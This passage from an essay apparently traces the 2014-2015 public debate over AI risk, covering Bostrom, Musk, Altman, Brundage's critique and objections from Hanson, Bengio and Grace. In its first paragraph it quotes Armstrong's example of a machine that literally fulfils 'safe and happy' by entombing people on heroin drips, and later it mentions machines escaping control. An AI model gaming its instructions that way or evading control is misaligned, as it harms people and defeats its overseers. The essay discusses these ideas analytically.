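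Gates had put the danger decades away, so the limits of AI in 2015 did not refute his warning. They did not refute Bostrom's either. He thought human-level machines had a fair chance of arriving by the middle of the century but might come much later, and that making them safe could be hard enough to require an early start. Brundage quotes an example from Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, in which a machine told to keep people "safe and happy" might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". The machine would be doing what its makers had asked, and knowing what computers were bad at in 2015 does not help people write better instructions.

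Brundage thought there were stronger objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so no single project could improve it vastly faster than the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might limit the intelligence of machines, as it may have limited that of whales and elephants, whose brains are bigger than ours. The researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds its progress, which weakens the idea that a machine working on its own design would improve explosively. All three questioned how quickly machines could surpass us, and a reader could accept all their points without taking any view about future generations.

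*Making AI Inevitable* gives another reason to doubt Bostrom's dates. Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts, but the paper suggests that many of those experts had probably absorbed the same ideas about a coming singularity. If so, even the claim that all five public figures made came partly from the circles of the 1990s. The paper does not show who had influenced the people surveyed.

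Like the journalists, most of the five left out the argument when they addressed the public. Only Altman explained at any length how a machine would come to do harm. A reporter who had heard only Musk's line about the demon could hardly have guessed that the problem was how to write down what people want. After Musk's private forecast of danger within ten years leaked, it also became fair to answer him by pointing to the state of AI in 2014.

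*Superintelligence* includes Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live in the future, in a boxed passage about how much of the universe humanity might reach. Brundage admired the book and summarised it carefully, but never mentioned those estimates. The argument that a machine might escape control does not depend on them, so Musk and Altman could have read Bostrom closely and come to fear AI without learning the movement's reason for prioritising it.
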